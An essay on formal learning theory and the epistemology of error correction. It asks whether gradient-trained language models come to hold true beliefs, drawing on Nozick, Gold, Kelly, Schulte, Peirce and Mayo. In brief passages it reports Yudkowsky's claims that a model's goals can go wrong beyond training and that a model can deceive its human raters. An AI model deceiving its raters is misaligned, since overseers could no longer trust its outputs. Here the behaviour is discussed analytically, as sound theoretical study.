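# Does error-correcting learning lead to true beliefs, and does it in gradient-trained models?

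## The argument that error correction leads to truth

Many learning methods are *error-correcting procedures*, in which a learner repeatedly gives an answer, compares it with some signal, and changes itself to reduce the mismatch. Experimental scientists work this way when they revise a theory after a failed prediction, and so do computer programs trained on data. Philosophers have long asked whether following such a procedure must eventually lead to true beliefs. Part of the answer is now mathematical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a field that grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s and studies which methods arrive at correct answers and under what assumptions.

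The question has gained a practical side with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers produce these models by error correction on a vast scale. If error correction as such leads to truth, people have a general reason to trust what the models have learned, over and above any checks on particular answers. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Gradient training, the method that produces today's language models, repeatedly detects and reduces errors.
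2. A procedure that repeatedly detects and reduces errors ends with true beliefs.
3. So the beliefs of gradient-trained models track the truth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a closely related argument in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he wrote. A faulty way of forming beliefs also leads to bad predictions, and on his account training then repairs the fault. He argued that goals get no such correction, because a model's goals can fit every training case and still go wrong elsewhere. He therefore expected abilities to spread to new situations more readily than good aims. Unlike the three-step argument, his claim about correction covers only predictions about the world. In the same list he denied that scores from human raters are a dependable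 ground truth, because raters make systematic errors and a model can deceive them.

### Why science makes it attractive

Much of the appeal of Premise 2 comes from science, where checking and revising seem to have replaced worse beliefs with better ones. Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper made correcting errors central to their accounts of inquiry, though in different ways.

Oliver Schulte described an error-correcting method for finding conservation laws in particle physics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Under a conservation law, the total of some quantity, such as electric charge, is the same before and after every reaction. Physicists use these laws to explain why some reactions that other known laws would allow never happen. Schulte's method adopts a set of laws that permits every reaction observed so far and rules out as many unobserved reactions as possible.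 It revises the set when a forbidden reaction is observed. On the existing evidence, the method finds laws whose predictions exactly match those of the conservation of charge, baryon number, and the muon, tau and lepton numbers, which are all part of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. The number of revisions can never exceed the number of known particles, around 200. Schulte also developed a version that can posit undetected particles, and on the known data it rediscovers the electron antineutrino.

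This is an excellent example of premise 2, but a selective one, because physicists had already decided what kind of law to look for and their detectors recorded real reactions. The method also guarantees only a set of laws that fits everything observed, not a true account of why the reactions happen.

### Tracking, reliability and convergence

The conclusion speaks of beliefs that "track the truth", a phrase that goes back to Robert Nozick's account of knowledge in 1981. Nozick spelled it out with two conditionals about a person and a proposition *p*:

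- if *p* were false, the person would not believe *p* (*sensitivity*);
- if *p* were true, the person would believe *p* (*adherence*).

Both conditions concern what would happen in circumstances close to the actual ones. A true belief can easily fail the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) retells a case from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which travellers mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot, and happen to find water under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was true, but they would have seen the same mirage and believed the same thing if the place had been dry.

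Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge, largely because it implies that an ordinary man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a demon who feeds him illusions. He would notice if someone had cut off his hands, but if he were the demon's victim, he would still believe that he wasn't. This is a problem for using Nozick's conditionals to define knowledge. Step 3 only needs them to describe how a belief depends on a fact, which they can still do.

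Alvin Goldman applies reliability to the process that produces beliefs rather than to a single belief. A process is reliable if a high proportion of the beliefs it produces are true. Goldman left the required proportion vague; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it must be well above 0.5 but need not reach 1.0. A *frequency* reading of the proportion counts only the beliefs the process actually produces, while a *propensity* reading also counts those it would produce in other possible circumstances. The difference matters in testing, because a model's score of 95 per cent on a thousand questions is a frequency, and any claim about its accuracy on questions nobody has asked requires the propensity.

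Beliefs can be reliable without tracking the truth. Someone who believes of every ticket in a million-ticket lottery that it will lose is right 999,999 times. But he would have believed that any given ticket would lose even if it had been the winner, so none of his beliefs is sensitive.

Learning theorists mostly prove *convergence in the limit*, which means that the learner settles on the correct answer after finitely many changes of mind, though it may not know that it has settled. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025), a paper on the logic of changing one's beliefs, defines this precisely. A method identifies the actual state of the world in the limit if, for every sound and complete stream of data about that state, after some point the method always names that state and no other. A stream is sound if it contains no false observations, and complete if it eventually includes every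 observation that can be made in that state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates convergence with an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. She examines ravens one at a time. When she sees the first black one, she concludes that all ravens are black, and she keeps that belief unless she sees one of another colour. Her method converges on the truth whatever colours the ravens are. If every raven she will ever see is black, her first conclusion is right and she never changes it. If one is not, she corrects herself when she sees it and is right from then on.

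Now suppose that the thousandth raven is white. From the first bird to the 999th, she believes falsely that all ravens are black and has no inkling of her error. Her belief fails Nozick's first conditional because she holds it even though it is false. Her ratio of true to false beliefs is also poor, at 1 to 999 by the thousandth raven, if her opinion after each bird counts as a separate belief. Even if all ravens were black, her belief would not track the truth. It would be true after 999 birds, but she would have held it just as firmly if a later raven were white. William James remarked that "no bell tolls" when science finds the right answer, and she too would have no sign that her belief was true.

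Some authors use the word "tracking" for both ideas, which can be confusing. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023), for instance, uses the phrase "long-term truth-tracking" in connection with identification in the limit. The ornithologist's method tracks the truth in that sense from her first day, although her belief about ravens in general does not track it in Nozick's sense on any of the first 999 days.

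So the third step of the argument doesn't follow from the second. Even if a procedure eventually "ends with true beliefs", nobody can say in advance when it will, so the beliefs a model has now may not "track the truth". Someone could accept both premises and still have no grounds for trusting a model whose training stopped last month.

### What a step of training does

In one sense, Premise 1 simply describes how engineers build models. A model of this kind is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training uses a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the training signal. To reduce the loss, *gradient descent* calculates, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Training consists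 mostly of repeating this process many times on many examples.

A toy model with a single parameter, θ, illustrates one training step. The model assigns a probability *p* to a statement being true, using the logistic function *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training starts with θ = 0, so *p* = 0.5.

The statement is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and the person who prepared the data has attached the label "true", which enters the calculation as *y* = 1. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Here that is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The slope of this loss with respect to θ works out as *p* − *y*, which is −0.5. With a step size of 1, gradient descent subtracts the slope from the parameter:

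θ = 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5

The logistic function turns 0.5 into a probability of 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. Two more steps on the same example raise the probability to 0.71 and then 0.76. With further training, it approaches 1. The model began undecided about a true statement and is becoming confident of it, which fits premise 1.

The same step occurs if the statement is "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false, and the person preparing the data believes it and labels it "true". The parameter is again 0, the probability 0.5 and *y* = 1, so the slope is −0.5, the parameter moves to 0.5 and the probability rises to 0.62. The training loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47 as before, but the loss calculated against the correct label would rise from 0.69 to 0.97. The calculation uses the label and no other information about Australia, so the step corrects error relative to the label.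 Whether it also corrects error relative to the facts depends on where the label came from.

More data does not remove this dependence. If nine out of ten labels for the Sydney statement are "true", repeated small steps will settle at a probability close to 0.9, because that minimises the average loss over those labels. Most labels might still be correct if people make mistakes at random, but not if most people make the same mistake. Yudkowsky makes the corresponding point about human raters in MIRI's list. He describes their errors as regular and predictable, so a model that learned to predict their answers perfectly would also have learned to predict their errors.

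Developers sometimes try to change the signal itself. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports Musk's plan to have Grok, the language model of his company xAI, rewrite its source material by adding missing information and "deleting errors", and then to retrain Grok on the result. Gradient descent would fit the model to the rewritten text whether or not the deleted material was wrong. xAI and an older version of Grok would have decided what was false before the retraining began.

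Language models have billions of parameters, while the toy model has one, and their training usually has two broad stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text, which is a word or part of a word. It receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The lower the probability it gave to the piece that actually follows, the larger its loss. The training target is whatever the writer wrote next, and nobody labels statements as true or false at this stage.

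*Reward training* comes later. The model produces whole answers, each answer gets a score, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people, from a second model that predicts what people prefer, or from an automatic checker, such as a program that runs code to see whether it works. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of Yudkowsky's list, quotes an interview with Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Amodei said that developers began with simple tasks such as mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks in the hope that the model will generalise beyond them, as it did when pretraining moved to a broad range of internet text.

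"Error" can therefore mean a mismatch with a label, a low probability for the word that came next, or a poor score, depending on the stage. Premise 1 is true in these senses, but premise 2 sounds plausible because readers take "error" to mean "false belief". The argument is valid only if "error" has the same meaning throughout, so its defenders have to show, for a given kind of training, that reducing error in the training sense also reduces false beliefs.

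### Four questions

Whether they can show it depends on four things.

1. **Is the truth reachable?** A learner can adopt only the answers in its *hypothesis space*. Someone who fits straight lines to points that lie on a curve can go on correcting for ever, and each correction may yield a better straight line, but none will yield the curve.

2. **Can the data discriminate between the truth and its rivals?** Clark Glymour asked in 1994 whether psychologists could discover how the mind divides into separate modules by studying what healthy and brain-damaged people can and cannot do. For some possible designs, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he argued that no amount of such evidence would distinguish one from another. Jeffrey Bub then showed that complete evidence about behaviour would settle the matter after all, given restrictive assumptions about how the modules connect.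 Without such assumptions an inquirer may have no errors left to correct and still hold the wrong theory.

3. **Is error measured against the truth?** In the Canberra example the label and the fact agree, and in the Sydney example they do not. For pretraining the question is how what people write relates to what is so, and for reward training how a high score relates to a correct answer.

4. **Does the correction reach the belief, or only the output?** A loss depends on what a model puts out. A clerk whose manager objects to one of his opinions may change his mind, or he may keep the opinion and stop voicing it, and the manager hears the same thing either way. To ask which of the two happens in a language model, one first has to say what would count as a belief in it, as distinct from a sentence it produces.

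## Convergence to the truth in the limit

No number of observed black ravens proves that all ravens are black. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach accepted this and sought something weaker than proof. He recommended estimating an event's probability by how often it has happened so far, and argued that this "straight rule" would approach the true probability in the long run if any method could. His student Hilary Putnam extended the idea from probabilities to all kinds of empirical hypotheses, according to Konstantin Genin's *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry* (2018). The cognitive scientist Mark Gold independently reached the same notion of success while studying how people acquire language. Kevin Kelly, Clark Glymour, Oliver Schulte and Genin have since worked out which questions allow this kind of success.

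### Streams, methods and success

In *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (2005), Schulte defines an inquiry as having four parts. A *data stream* is an infinite sequence of observations, such as black, white, black, black, and so on. The *background assumptions* are the streams that the inquirer considers possible. The *hypotheses* are answers to the inquirer's question, exactly one of which is correct on each possible stream. A *method* is a rule that takes any finite run of observations and returns either one of the hypotheses or "no opinion yet".

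A method succeeds on a stream if it converges to the hypothesis that is correct for that stream, and it *solves* the problem if it succeeds on every stream that the background assumptions allow. Streams have no probabilities in this framework, so success on all the others can't offset failure on one.

A hypothesis can be "correct" in this sense without being true. In Schulte's example, "all ravens are black" counts as correct even if a white raven lives where nobody will ever see it, because the hypothesis fits every observation. He leaves it to the inquirer to decide what correctness should mean. A proof that a method converges to a correct hypothesis therefore shows that it converges to the truth only if observation would eventually expose a false hypothesis.

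The ornithologist's bold method solves the raven problem. A more careful colleague accepts only what her observations entail. She has no opinion on whether all ravens are black until she sees a white one, and then she concludes that they are not. She never believes anything false, but if all the ravens are black she never answers the question, so her method fails on that one stream. Schulte objects that she wanted an answer and chose a method that may never give her one. He does not call her irrational, and he grants that the next raven could always be white.

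The other standard example comes from Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". It applies to things examined before some time *t* if they are green, and to everything else if it is blue. Every green emerald examined before *t* is also grue, so the evidence until then fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Schulte allows a different grue, grue(*t*), for each critical time *t*. If all emeralds are grue(3), the first two examined are green and the rest are blue. Suppose the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green or that all are grue(*t*) for some whole number *t*.

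The natural rule is to conjecture that all emeralds are green until a blue one appears. If the first blue emerald is the seventh, the inquirer switches to grue(7) and never needs to change again, so this rule solves the problem. Under a "gruesome" rule, she always conjectures that the next emerald will be blue. After two green ones she conjectures grue(3), after three grue(4), and so on. If all emeralds are green, each conjecture fails and she replaces it with another that fits all the evidence so far. She corrects errors forever without reaching the truth, even though "all emeralds are green" was among her hypotheses from the start.

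This is a counterexample to premise 2, the claim that a procedure which repeatedly detects and reduces errors ends with true beliefs. The inquirer fails because of the order in which she tries her hypotheses, even though the truth is reachable, the data would expose every false rival, and she measures error against the facts. The case against her rule uses only the facts about which sequences of emeralds are possible, so it does not depend on green being a more natural colour than grue. People who spoke a language with "grue" as a basic word would reach the same conclusion.

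### What makes a question solvable

A hypothesis is *verifiable* if, whenever it is correct, the inquirer will eventually make observations that rule out all its rivals. It is *refutable* if, whenever it is incorrect, she will eventually make observations that rule it out. Both properties depend on the background assumptions, which determine what the rivals are. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable, because one white raven establishes it and no number of black ravens rules it out. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. "All emeralds are grue(3)" is both, since the inquirer will know whether it is correct by the time she sees the third emerald.

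These two properties are enough to state exactly which problems have a solution. Take a *countable* set of rival hypotheses, meaning one that somebody could write out as a list, even if the list never ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this characterisation theorem, which Kelly proved in 1996:

*Some method solves the problem in the limit if and only if each hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses.*

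A disjunction is a claim of the form "this, or that, or that". The proof is short in both directions.

Suppose first that every hypothesis breaks up into refutable claims in this way. A learner can put the claims from all the hypotheses into one list and, after each observation, conjecture the hypothesis that the first unrefuted claim belongs to. At least one claim is correct, because one of the hypotheses is. Only finitely many incorrect claims come before the first correct one, and observation eventually refutes each of them. From then on, the learner keeps the first correct claim, and so the correct hypothesis.

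Now suppose that some method solves the problem, and take any hypothesis H. For each number *n*, consider the claim "from the *n*th observation onwards, this method always gives H". Each claim is refutable, because if it is false the method will give something else at the *n*th observation or later. The method settles on H on exactly the streams where H is correct, so H is equivalent to the disjunction of these claims for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

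The first half of the proof uses an old idea, which *Mechanical Turkeys* (2023), the abstract of a talk on long-run learning, describes as "learning by enumeration" for the task of predicting the next observation. The inquirer lists the hypotheses from most to least plausible and predicts from the first one that still fits the data. Even if her ranking is badly wrong, she will eventually rely on the true hypothesis, provided it is on the list. The gruesome rule fails because it never reaches "all emeralds are green", even though no green emerald could refute that hypothesis.

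The proof also assumes that the inquirer can tell when the evidence has refuted a claim. A computer may need a long calculation to find out. Kelly and Schulte found a hypothesis that a step-by-step procedure can assess correctly in the limit, but only if the procedure may keep the hypothesis for a while after the data have refuted it. Requiring inquirers to correct the error at once by dropping the hypothesis would make the problem unsolvable, even for inquirers with powers well beyond those of any computer.

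### Swans, and a question no method can settle

The theorem applies even to hypotheses that are not refutable, as long as they break up into claims that are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an inquirer who knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black, and wants to know which. If she has seen 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either colour could still be the exception, and seeing any finite number of further swans would not refute either hypothesis.

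The ornithologist's policy of keeping a conjecture until something refutes it, which people associate with Karl Popper, fails here. If the inquirer starts with "all but finitely many are white" and from then on sees only black swans, she can count each one as another exception. Her belief is false, but no observation ever contradicts it.

The inquirer succeeds if she follows a majority rule, keeping her conjecture unless more than 70 per cent of the swans she has seen are of the other colour. Suppose she sees 30 white swans and then only black ones. She conjectures white until the 71st black swan, when 71 of the 101 swans she has seen are black, and then switches to black permanently. Whichever hypothesis is correct, the exceptions eventually stop and the majority's share approaches 100 per cent. The figure of 70 has no special importance.

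The proof of the theorem leads to much the same rule. "All but finitely many swans are white" means that at most 0 are black, or at most 1, or at most 2, and so on, and each of these claims is refutable. We can list these claims alternately with the corresponding claims about white swans: at most 0 black, at most 0 white, at most 1 black, at most 1 white, and so on. After five white swans and three black, the first claim not yet refuted is "at most 3 are black", so the method conjectures white. In general, it chooses the colour that has appeared more often, and it chooses white if there is a tie.

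Now take away what the inquirer knew. She watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, any sequence at all is possible, and she wants to know whether it contains infinitely many 1s. No method solves this problem. To prove it, imagine an adversary who knows her method and chooses each digit after seeing her latest answer. When she answers "finitely many", or has no opinion, the adversary supplies a 1. When she answers "infinitely many", the adversary supplies a 0. There are only a few ways this can go:

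- If she settles on "finitely many", she receives 1s for ever after, so there are infinitely many and she is wrong.
- If she settles on "infinitely many", she receives 0s for ever after, so there are only finitely many 1s and she is wrong.
- If she keeps changing her answer, or ends with no opinion, she never settles on an answer at all.

The adversary is only a device for constructing a sequence that defeats the learner's method. Every sequence is possible, so this one is too, and the same construction works against any method.

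The swan problem is the same question if we write 0 for a white swan and 1 for a black one, so that "all but finitely many swans are white" becomes "there are finitely many 1s". The only difference is the background assumption that one of the two colours eventually stops appearing, which turns an impossible problem into an easy one. To defeat a method that would otherwise succeed, the adversary has to keep switching for ever between runs of 0s and runs of 1s. The resulting sequence has infinitely many of each, which the assumption rules out.

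She can never check that assumption, because every finite run of swans is compatible with both it and its denial. Suppose that it is false and that black and white swans alternate. After the first bird, neither colour ever exceeds 70 per cent, so an inquirer following the majority rule never changes her conjecture again. She settles on a hypothesis, as she would if the assumption were true, but that hypothesis and its only rival are both false. Statisticians call a learner *misspecified* when its hypothesis space does not contain the truth. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) gives a theorem on when a learner can eventually stop making prediction errors, but the guarantee likewise holds only if the target is in the class of possibilities assumed at the start. The paper calls the choice of that class "a separate epistemic commitment".

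An inquirer who wants to predict every next digit, after perhaps some early mistakes, must first narrow the possible sequences to a countable set, meaning one that can be listed. If her method makes no mistakes after the first *n* digits, those digits and the method together determine the whole sequence. There are only countably many ways for a sequence to begin, so each method succeeds on only countably many sequences, and the set of all sequences is uncountable. If she can narrow the possibilities to a countable set, learning by enumeration works. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets proved a similar result for a more general notion of observation in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016). A learner can identify the actual state of the world only if there are countably many possible states and each state permits some observation after which the claim that it is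 the actual one becomes refutable.

Whether a learner converges to the truth also depends on the kind of data. Gold studied learners who hear sentences of a language and have to identify the language. Suppose the only letter is *a*, and the language contains either every string of *a*s or only the strings up to some maximum length. No learner can identify every such language from correct sentences alone. A teacher can repeat *a* until the learner guesses a maximum of one, then add *aa* until the learner guesses two, and so on. A learner who follows the teacher every time ends up hearing every string but never settles on the language that contains them all. If he instead guesses that language when the true one has a maximum length, no sentence he hears will contradict his guess. The problem becomes easy if somebody also tells him which strings are not in the language, because he can guess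 "every string" until he hears of one that is excluded.

An inquirer who eventually answers each of her questions correctly may never be right about all of them at once. Kelly and Glymour (1989), in *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, distinguished a learner who at some point has the complete truth from one who eventually settles each sentence. Suppose the ornithologist studies infinitely many species and asks of each whether all its members are black. The bold method eventually answers each question correctly. But there are uncountably many possible combinations of answers, and a method has only countably many outputs, so no method converges to the complete truth about all the species. "Ends with true beliefs", in premise 2, could describe either kind of learner, but it is true of this ornithologist only in the sense that she eventually settles each question.

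### No signal on arrival

James's remark that no bell tolls suggests the objection that a guarantee of reaching the truth is worth little to an inquirer who cannot tell whether she has reached it. Learning theorists reply that for many questions no method could let her tell, because she would need observations that ruled out every rival to her hypothesis. "All ravens are black", for example, is not verifiable, so she will never have such observations for it. If she insists on certainty before answering, then like the careful colleague she may never answer. According to Genin, Daniel Steel argued in 2010 that any method that succeeds in the limit has to generalise beyond its evidence. The proof uses no empirical premise, so it does not rely on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which David Hume had said nobody could justify without arguing in a circle.

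This is a good reason to generalise, but it gives the inquirer no reason to think that her present answer is right. For some problems, though, her method never needs more than *n* changes of mind. If she has already made *n*, her current answer must be correct, because the method has to end up right and cannot change again. For example, Schulte's search for conservation laws has a limit of about 200 revisions. A physicist who had made all 200 would know that her laws fit every reaction anyone will ever observe, assuming they are the kind of law the method looks for. With fewer revisions, she could not know this.

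### The short run

Rudolf Carnap objected in 1945 that infinitely many other rules converge in the long run just as Reichenbach's straight rule does, and Wesley Salmon later pressed the same objection. In Schulte's example, somebody estimates a coin's chance of landing heads as 1 for the first thousand tosses, whatever the results, and then switches to the straight rule. His estimates still approach the true probability. Similarly, we can change any method that solves a problem so that it gives any hypothesis we choose on any evidence we choose, without changing its other outputs. The new method still solves the problem, so success in the limit is compatible with any belief today.

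Learning theorists answer this by asking that the inquirer succeed eventually and change her mind as seldom as possible on the way. She changes her mind when she gives up a hypothesis she had adopted. The theorists compare methods by the most changes each might need on any possible stream.

In the emerald problem, the natural rule needs at most one change of conjecture. Suppose instead that an inquirer sees one green emerald and conjectures that all emeralds are grue(3). If the next two are also green, she has to give this up. If green emeralds keep coming, she must eventually conjecture that all emeralds are green, or she will fail on the all-green stream. The next emerald might then be blue, which forces a second change. The same can happen to anyone who conjectures a grue hypothesis after seeing only green emeralds. To keep to the minimum of one change, an inquirer who has seen only green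 emeralds must either conjecture that all emeralds are green or have no opinion.

Schulte remarks that this determines which generalisation an inquirer should adopt but not when, since she could look at a million green emeralds before committing herself. To rule out such delay, in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* (2001) he also rejects a method if some other successful method never settles later and sometimes settles earlier. He and Kelly proved that the natural rule is the only one that meets both requirements for the emeralds. This fully answers Salmon's objection for this problem, since the two requirements determine what the inquirer should conjecture after every observation.

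The general result is an Ockham theorem, named after the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. It measures simplicity by a procedure of elimination:

1. Give rank 0 to every verifiable hypothesis and strike it out.
2. Give rank 1 to each hypothesis that is verifiable now that the first group has gone, and strike it out too.
3. Continue in this way, and count hypotheses with higher ranks as simpler.

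The grue hypotheses get rank 0. "All emeralds are green" gets rank 1, because it becomes verifiable only after the grue hypotheses are removed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a problem is solvable with at most *n* changes of mind exactly when this procedure removes every hypothesis and no rank exceeds *n*. A method achieves the best possible bound only if every hypothesis it adopts is the single simplest one that fits the evidence, and it changes its mind only when the evidence refutes that hypothesis. An inquirer who starts with a less simple hypothesis risks an extra change of mind, as happened with grue(3).

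The reply to Salmon is impressive where it applies, but whether it rules out a bizarre conjecture depends heavily on which other bizarre conjectures the inquirer is willing to consider. Schulte considers a version of the emerald problem in which the critical times stop at some number, say 1,000. If the inquirer only wants to avoid changing her mind, she should now wait for the thousandth emerald, when the evidence will settle the question. If she puts speed first, two rules tie for the fewest changes of mind, one that conjectures green from the start and one that conjectures grue(1000). The theory therefore doesn't favour green over grue(1000) for the first 999 emeralds.

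The reply also doesn't help with problems where the number of mind changes has no limit, such as the swans. An adversary can show the inquirer black swans until she conjectures black, then white swans until she conjectures white, and repeat this any finite number of times before showing only one colour from then on. This works against every method that solves the problem, so all of them do equally badly in the worst case. The Ockham ranking doesn't help either, because neither hypothesis about the swans is verifiable, which leaves the procedure with nothing to strike out at its first step. Learning theorists have extended the count of mind changes to transfinite numbers, which lets them compare methods on some unbounded problems, but not on the swans, because no observation ever limits how many changes are still to come.

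The theorems assume that observations can contradict a false hypothesis outright, and Elliott Sober doubted that they could apply to statistical hypotheses, which observations never contradict in this way. A coin with a 90 per cent chance of heads could still land tails a million times in a row, though this is extremely improbable. Genin's *Research Statement* describes how he generalised the framework to statistical inference in response. In the generalised version, a method's chance of giving the true hypothesis must approach 100 per cent as the sample grows. He and Kelly proved a characterisation theorem for this kind of success in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017). A fall in that chance when more data arrive is the statistical counterpart of abandoning a true belief. For instance, a test might have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that a vaccine works with 1,000 patients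 but only an 80 per cent chance with 1,500. Common statistical methods can produce such falls, but Genin showed that in many situations an inquirer can keep them below any chosen size.

But even where the reply works perfectly, it concerns how often beliefs change, not how often they are true. The ornithologist who was wrong for 999 birds does faultlessly by this standard. She changed her mind only once, the minimum for any method that solves her problem, and did so as soon as the evidence required it. The Ockham theorem also gives no reason to think that the simplest hypothesis is true. Kelly compares simplicity to a straight highway that reaches the same destination as the back roads with fewer turns. Preferring the simplest hypothesis is a good choice in that sense, but it doesn't show how far one still is from the truth.

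## Whether repeated testing eliminates false beliefs

Charles Sanders Peirce thought that science deserves trust because it corrects itself. By "induction" he meant the experimental testing of a theory. He admitted that its conclusion may be wrong at any stage, "yet the further application of the same method must correct the error." The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls this Peirce's *self-correcting thesis* in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2005). In the strong version that Romero and Sprenger (2021) describe, the scientific method guarantees convergence to true theories in the long run. This version is premise 2 with experimental testing as the procedure.

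### Estimating a proportion

Peirce's clearest example is an urn of balls, some of them white. An inquirer draws *s* balls at random, putting each one back before she draws the next, and takes the proportion of white balls in her sample as an estimate of the true proportion *p*. Her estimate will usually be off by a little. Peirce measured the error in units of

*e* = √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*s*)

and gave a table of how often it stays within various limits, which Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, reproduces. Half the time the error is less than 0.477*e*, and 99 times out of 100 it is less than 1.821*e*. If half the balls are white and she draws 100, *e* is about 0.07. Her estimate will then be within 3.4 percentage points of the truth in half of all such samples, and within 13 points in 99 out of 100. If she draws 10,000 balls, these margins shrink to a tenth of their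 size.

This is more useful than convergence in the limit, because the inquirer can work out how far off she is likely to be after a given number of draws. Mayo reports that Isaac Levi read Peirce's thesis this way. If the inquirer's present sample is one of the rare misleading ones, a new sample will very probably correct the error, so Peirce did not need an infinite future in which the true value emerges.

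The calculation assumes that she draws at random. Hans Reichenbach's defence of the straight rule does not. Suppose that the proportion of white balls among those drawn approaches some limit as the draws go on for ever. The straight rule uses this observed proportion as its estimate, so by the definition of a limit, the estimate eventually stays within any given margin of the limit, however small. There may be no limit. For example, if white and black balls come in alternating runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the proportion of white keeps swinging between about a third and two thirds. But when there is no limit, no other rule could find one either, so the inquirer loses nothing by using the straight rule.

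The proof is correct, but it covers only the long run and so provides nothing like Peirce's margins.

*Epistemologies and Apologies* (1986), an article on the justification of reasoning, reports a further objection from Brian Skyrms to the broader claim that induction will work if any method does. Suppose that spinning a bottle correctly predicts the weather every day. Someone who reasons inductively will notice the bottle's record and correctly expect it to continue, but her own forecasts, based on past weather, may still be poor. She could start using the bottle, but only if she had thought to record its predictions.

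### When a theory fails

Larry Laudan, in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* (1981), argued that the urn example makes self-correction look easier than it is. According to Mayo, he required a self-correcting method to eventually reject false hypotheses and to replace them with better ones. When someone is estimating a proportion, a larger sample can do both, because the sample that shows the old estimate is wrong also provides a new one. But someone testing a theory may learn only that it is false. Laudan wrote that the method then "specifies no technique for generating an alternative" closer to the truth.

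For example, astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory of gravity predicted from the pull of the known planets. Measuring the discrepancy any number of times would not have given them general relativity, which explained it in 1915.

Laudan also considered a weaker requirement, that scientists can tell whether a proposed alternative is closer to the truth than the theory it would replace. But *Epistemologies and Apologies* recounts W. V. O. Quine's complaint that "nearer than" is defined for numbers and not for theories. An estimate of 48 per cent is plainly nearer to 50 than one of 40 per cent, but nobody has an equally plain way to tell which of two false accounts of gravity is nearer to the truth.

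Peirce later gave a fuller account of where new theories come from, as Bakalis (2010) describes in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*. In his earlier papers, Peirce held that only induction corrects itself. By 1903 he was saying that induction does so together with deduction, which derives predictions from a hypothesis, and *abduction*, which produces the hypothesis. This fills the gap in Peirce's description of science, but it doesn't answer Laudan, who wanted a reason to expect the new hypothesis to be better. The inquirer with the gruesome rule also had a new hypothesis whenever the old one failed, but she never got closer to the truth about emeralds.

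Mayo (2010) agrees that evidence against a hypothesis does not by itself point to a more accurate replacement. She denies that self-correction requires one.

### Severe tests

In Mayo's view, tests correct errors to the extent that they are *severe*. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the results agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well had it been false. The second condition resembles Nozick's sensitivity, but it requires only a high probability of finding the error.

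A belief's long survival is weak evidence that it is true. Peirce used the term "crude induction" for accepting a claim merely because no evidence against it has turned up, and he thought this "as weak an inference as any that I would not positively condemn." An ornithologist who believes that all ravens are black reasons this way if she has no idea how likely she would have been to meet a white one if any existed. Such reasoning may eventually correct itself, but "with a bang!", as Mayo puts it, when a counterexample suddenly appears.

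One of her examples of a better test is a trial of whether ten years of hormone replacement therapy raises women's risk of cancer. Researchers randomly assign half the women to the treatment and compare the two groups. They calculate how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the treatment had no effect. If that probability is very small, they have evidence that the treatment raises the risk. If they are mistaken, further trials will rarely show such a large difference, and so will probably expose the mistake.

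The calculation only works if the data are linked to the world in the right way, and random assignment provides that link here. If the women had chosen whether to take hormones, those who did might have differed from the others in wealth or health, and that could have caused the difference in cancer rates.

How researchers choose their hypothesis also matters. Suppose they look at 20 unrelated measures of health, none of which the treatment affects, and test each for a difference that chance would produce only 5 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one measure shows such a difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the researchers report only that one, they have used a test that would probably have produced a positive result whether or not the treatment worked. Mayo points out that Peirce already required researchers to choose the property to be tested before looking at the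 sample.

People can directly check a link like a weighing scale. They put standard weights on the scale, note any regular error, and subtract it from later readings. Mayo argues that a scale that works for known weights must also work for unknown ones, unless people's ignorance of a weight somehow affects the scale. Peirce considered a demon that interferes in this way and conceded that induction assumes there is none.

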